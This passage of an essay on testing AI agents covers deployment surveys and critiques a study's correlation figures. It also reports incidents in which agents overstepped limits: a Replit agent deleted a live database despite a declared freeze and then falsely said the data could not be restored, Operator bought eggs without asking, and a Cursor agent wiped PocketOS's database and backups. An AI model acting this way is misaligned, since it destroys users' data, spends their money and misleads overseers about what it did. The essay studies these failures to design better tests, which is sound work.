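Over four stretches, the success rate is then about 90%. The agent is as error-prone as before, but the employee now repairs about one stretch per case. If the employee catches only half of the faulty stretches, perhaps because most of the work looks fine, the success rate drops to 57%.

A test of this agent alone could therefore give 30% while the bank's live record shows 90%, and both figures would be correct. If the bank later removed the reviews to save money, the live record would be a poor guide to how the agent would then perform, and a tailored test without the employee would predict this much better.

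However, a short run doesn't always end in a review. The survey asked about the steps an agent takes before a user intervenes, and intervening could include a customer typing her next message. The missing-card agent makes only a few calls between messages, but the customer can't tell whether it applied the thirty-day address rule.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues conclude that teams make their agents reliable through this kind of system design. The explanation is plausible, but the main results cover only agents that reached production or a pilot. Teams that abandoned their agents may also have used short runs and human checks. The interviewed teams were also using 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, and some may have allowed longer runs after switching to newer models.

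### Confidence in updates at 27 companies

A second survey asked directly about forecasts of change. Lu, Xu and colleagues, who built the *AlphaEval* benchmark, invited 50 companies affiliated with a start-up accelerator to answer a questionnaire in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 27 that replied, 13 were in early commercial use, six had deployed at scale, and the other eight were still testing a concept or running an internal pilot.

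In the questionnaire, 17 of the 27 companies (63%) reported low confidence that the new version was better after each model update or prompt change. Two had no confidence and seven had high confidence. The remaining company did not yet update often enough to answer.

Of the 27 companies, seven (25.9%) had no explicit evaluation criteria, nine inspected a small set of model answers by hand, three had automated tests on a structured data set, and six had a working cycle of A/B tests. At 19 companies, developers did the testing as a side task.

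These figures describe young companies connected to one accelerator, and nearly half of those invited didn't reply. Even a random sample of 27 would have a margin of error of about 18 points on the 63%. The companies make several kinds of AI products, so the answers aren't specifically about agents that call tools.

A company that reported low confidence may still have improved its product every month without being able to prove it, and a company may have been confident only because its test was too easy. The published answers link high confidence to having an established evaluation system and low confidence to lacking one. If respondents saw the options in that form, a company with a good test and low confidence had no accurate answer to choose. The survey shows that many of these companies wanted better evidence about changes, but it doesn't show which kind of test would have provided it.

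### The correlations of 0.41 and 0.83

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) seems to offer the missing evidence. It reports that accuracy alone has a correlation of 0.41 with "production success", compared with 0.83 for CLEAR, a score that combines cost, latency, efficacy (task success), assurance (safety and rule-following) and reliability. Later work cites this result, including *EnterpriseVal* (2026), which uses it as evidence that expert judgement of production success correlates far more strongly with a multi-part score than with accuracy.

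Mehta ran six agents on 300 business tasks and recruited 15 people who lead AI deployments at companies. Each expert looked at results from 40 randomly assigned tasks and rated readiness to deploy on a five-point scale. The study's measure of "production success" is this rating. No agent went into production, so there were no customers or live failures, and Mehta did not later check whether the experts had been right.

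The paper doesn't state what each data point in the correlations represents. If each is an agent, there are only six, and standard 95% intervals run from about −0.60 to 0.92 for accuracy and from 0.06 to 0.98 for CLEAR. Mehta gives a p-value of 0.03 for the correlation of 0.41, which would require about 28 data points. That doesn't match the number of agents (six), experts (15) or tasks each expert saw (40).

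Accuracy was also unlikely to predict anything, because the six agents' scores ranged only from 68.7% to 74.1%. With 300 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about five points, nearly as large as that range.

The accuracy scores are in doubt. The main results give 72.3% for an agent based on GPT-4 and 70.3% for an agent tuned to the business tasks. But averaging the scores Mehta publishes for each of the six fields, weighted by the number of tasks, gives 70.5% for the GPT-4 agent and 73.4% for the tuned one, which reverses their order. If the experts preferred the tuned agent, which had the best scores for reliability and rule-following, correcting this error would raise the correlation for accuracy.

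The correlations may also be circular, because the paper doesn't say whether the experts saw the cost and reliability figures that go into CLEAR. If they did, a high correlation would partly reflect their use of those figures. The experts said they valued reliability most, followed by compliance with policy and cost, which is useful when designing a test. But the correlations can't show that CLEAR predicts live success better than accuracy does.

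### Replit's deleted database

Incidents show real outcomes, but each is only a single case. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

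According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything. But the platform used one database for both development and the live application, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised. The agent's later explanation attributed the deletion to panic after its queries returned no data, but a model generates such explanations after the event, so they aren't reliable evidence of the cause.

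A general coding benchmark such as SWE-bench would probably miss this failure, because it includes no live customer data and no freeze. A tailored test could give the agent write access to a copy of the database, declare a freeze, return some empty results and fail any run that altered a record. If the agent deleted data in only 1% of runs, the test would need hundreds of runs to catch it reliably.

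A check of the agent's permissions would have found the danger without running the agent. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate development and live databases. According to Replit's current documentation, changes made in development no longer directly modify live data once an application is published. This separation protects customers even if the model is as likely as before to make changes during a freeze.

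A tester could also check for false statements about recovery, like this one, by deleting sample data, asking the agent whether the data can be restored, and comparing its answer with what the platform can do. SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so a general test of the model's honesty might not have exposed this fault.

### An unconfirmed purchase

Before releasing Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, OpenAI had measured a failure very similar to one that Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler later reported. In an article republished by the NZ Herald, Fowler wrote that he asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Without asking him, it bought a dozen for $13.19, more than double the price on another site. Fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, the amount recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident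 1028*. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

When OpenAI launched Operator, it reported record results on two general benchmarks of browser use, WebArena and WebVoyager. *Computer Use Gains Momentum* reports that Operator's underlying model had a success rate of 87% on WebVoyager and 38.1% on OSWorld, which also includes desktop applications. These scores measure whether an agent can complete tasks, so Fowler could not use them to judge how often Operator would ask before spending money.

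OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), published with the product, describes two tailored tests, one of which ran the model without safeguards on 100 requests resembling those OpenAI expected from users. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Five of these were hard to reverse or potentially severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

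OpenAI then trained the agent to ask for confirmation before actions with outside effects. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the agent asked in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have. If that rate applied to purchases and the failures were independent, there would be a 57% chance that at least one of ten purchases went through unconfirmed.

The tailored test had shown that Operator would sometimes fail to ask for confirmation, and OpenAI released it as a limited preview anyway. But the test may not have covered Fowler's situation. In both examples that OpenAI published, the user asks for the risky action, such as sending an email, while Fowler asked only for a search. A bank could add such cases by having customers ask what a replacement card costs and failing any run in which the agent orders one.

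An average over 20 categories can also hide the result for the category where mistakes are most expensive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), for a later product, reports confirmation in 91.0% of cases overall and 100% for financial transactions. According to the card, the overall figure is too low because the evaluation wrongly counted many confirmations as missing. The financial score is more useful to someone worried about purchases, but OpenAI doesn't say how many transactions it tested, so the true failure rate could be well above zero.

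### A database and its backups

In April 2026, an agent in Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that a single call to the cloud provider, Railway, removed the backups as well. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

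This combination of model and scaffold was among the strongest in *AlphaEval*, but a high average score there does not show whether an agent will delete a database it can access. A tailored test could have given the agent a routine task and a credential with more permissions than the task required, then checked whether it used the extra permissions.

Such a test would still have missed the weakness in the backups if the test environment handled them differently. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed both the agent and Railway, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. A recovery drill, in which staff delete a disposable database on the same service and try to restore it, would have exposed the backup problem and would protect against careless employees as well as agents.

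*AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes a similar case, in which the final cut of a Swedish reality programme was reportedly lost.

### Why these sources can't give failure rates

Incident counts don't show how often agents fail. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security vendor Cyera, presents 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, but nobody knows how many runs those cases came from. The failure rate would be 1.9% if there were 10,000 runs and 0.019% if there were a million. The count of failures is also incomplete, because many companies never report theirs.

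Reported cases are also unusual, because a deleted database attracts attention while a replacement card that never arrives may produce only a complaint. Incident counts can't be used to rank agents either, since a model that appears in many reports may be dangerous or just widely used. It is easy to design a test that would have caught a known failure, but the same test may not catch the next one.

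Surveys have a different gap, because respondents can describe only what they have noticed. A team that reads hundreds of conversations a month can look worse than a team that does no audit, because it finds more failures.

To estimate its own rate, the bank needs random audits and a count of all the requests its agent handles. It can check every request for severe errors that always leave a trace, such as a deleted record. If it finds none in 30,000 requests, the upper limit on the rate of such errors is about 0.01%, as long as the agent, its permissions and the mix of requests stay the same.
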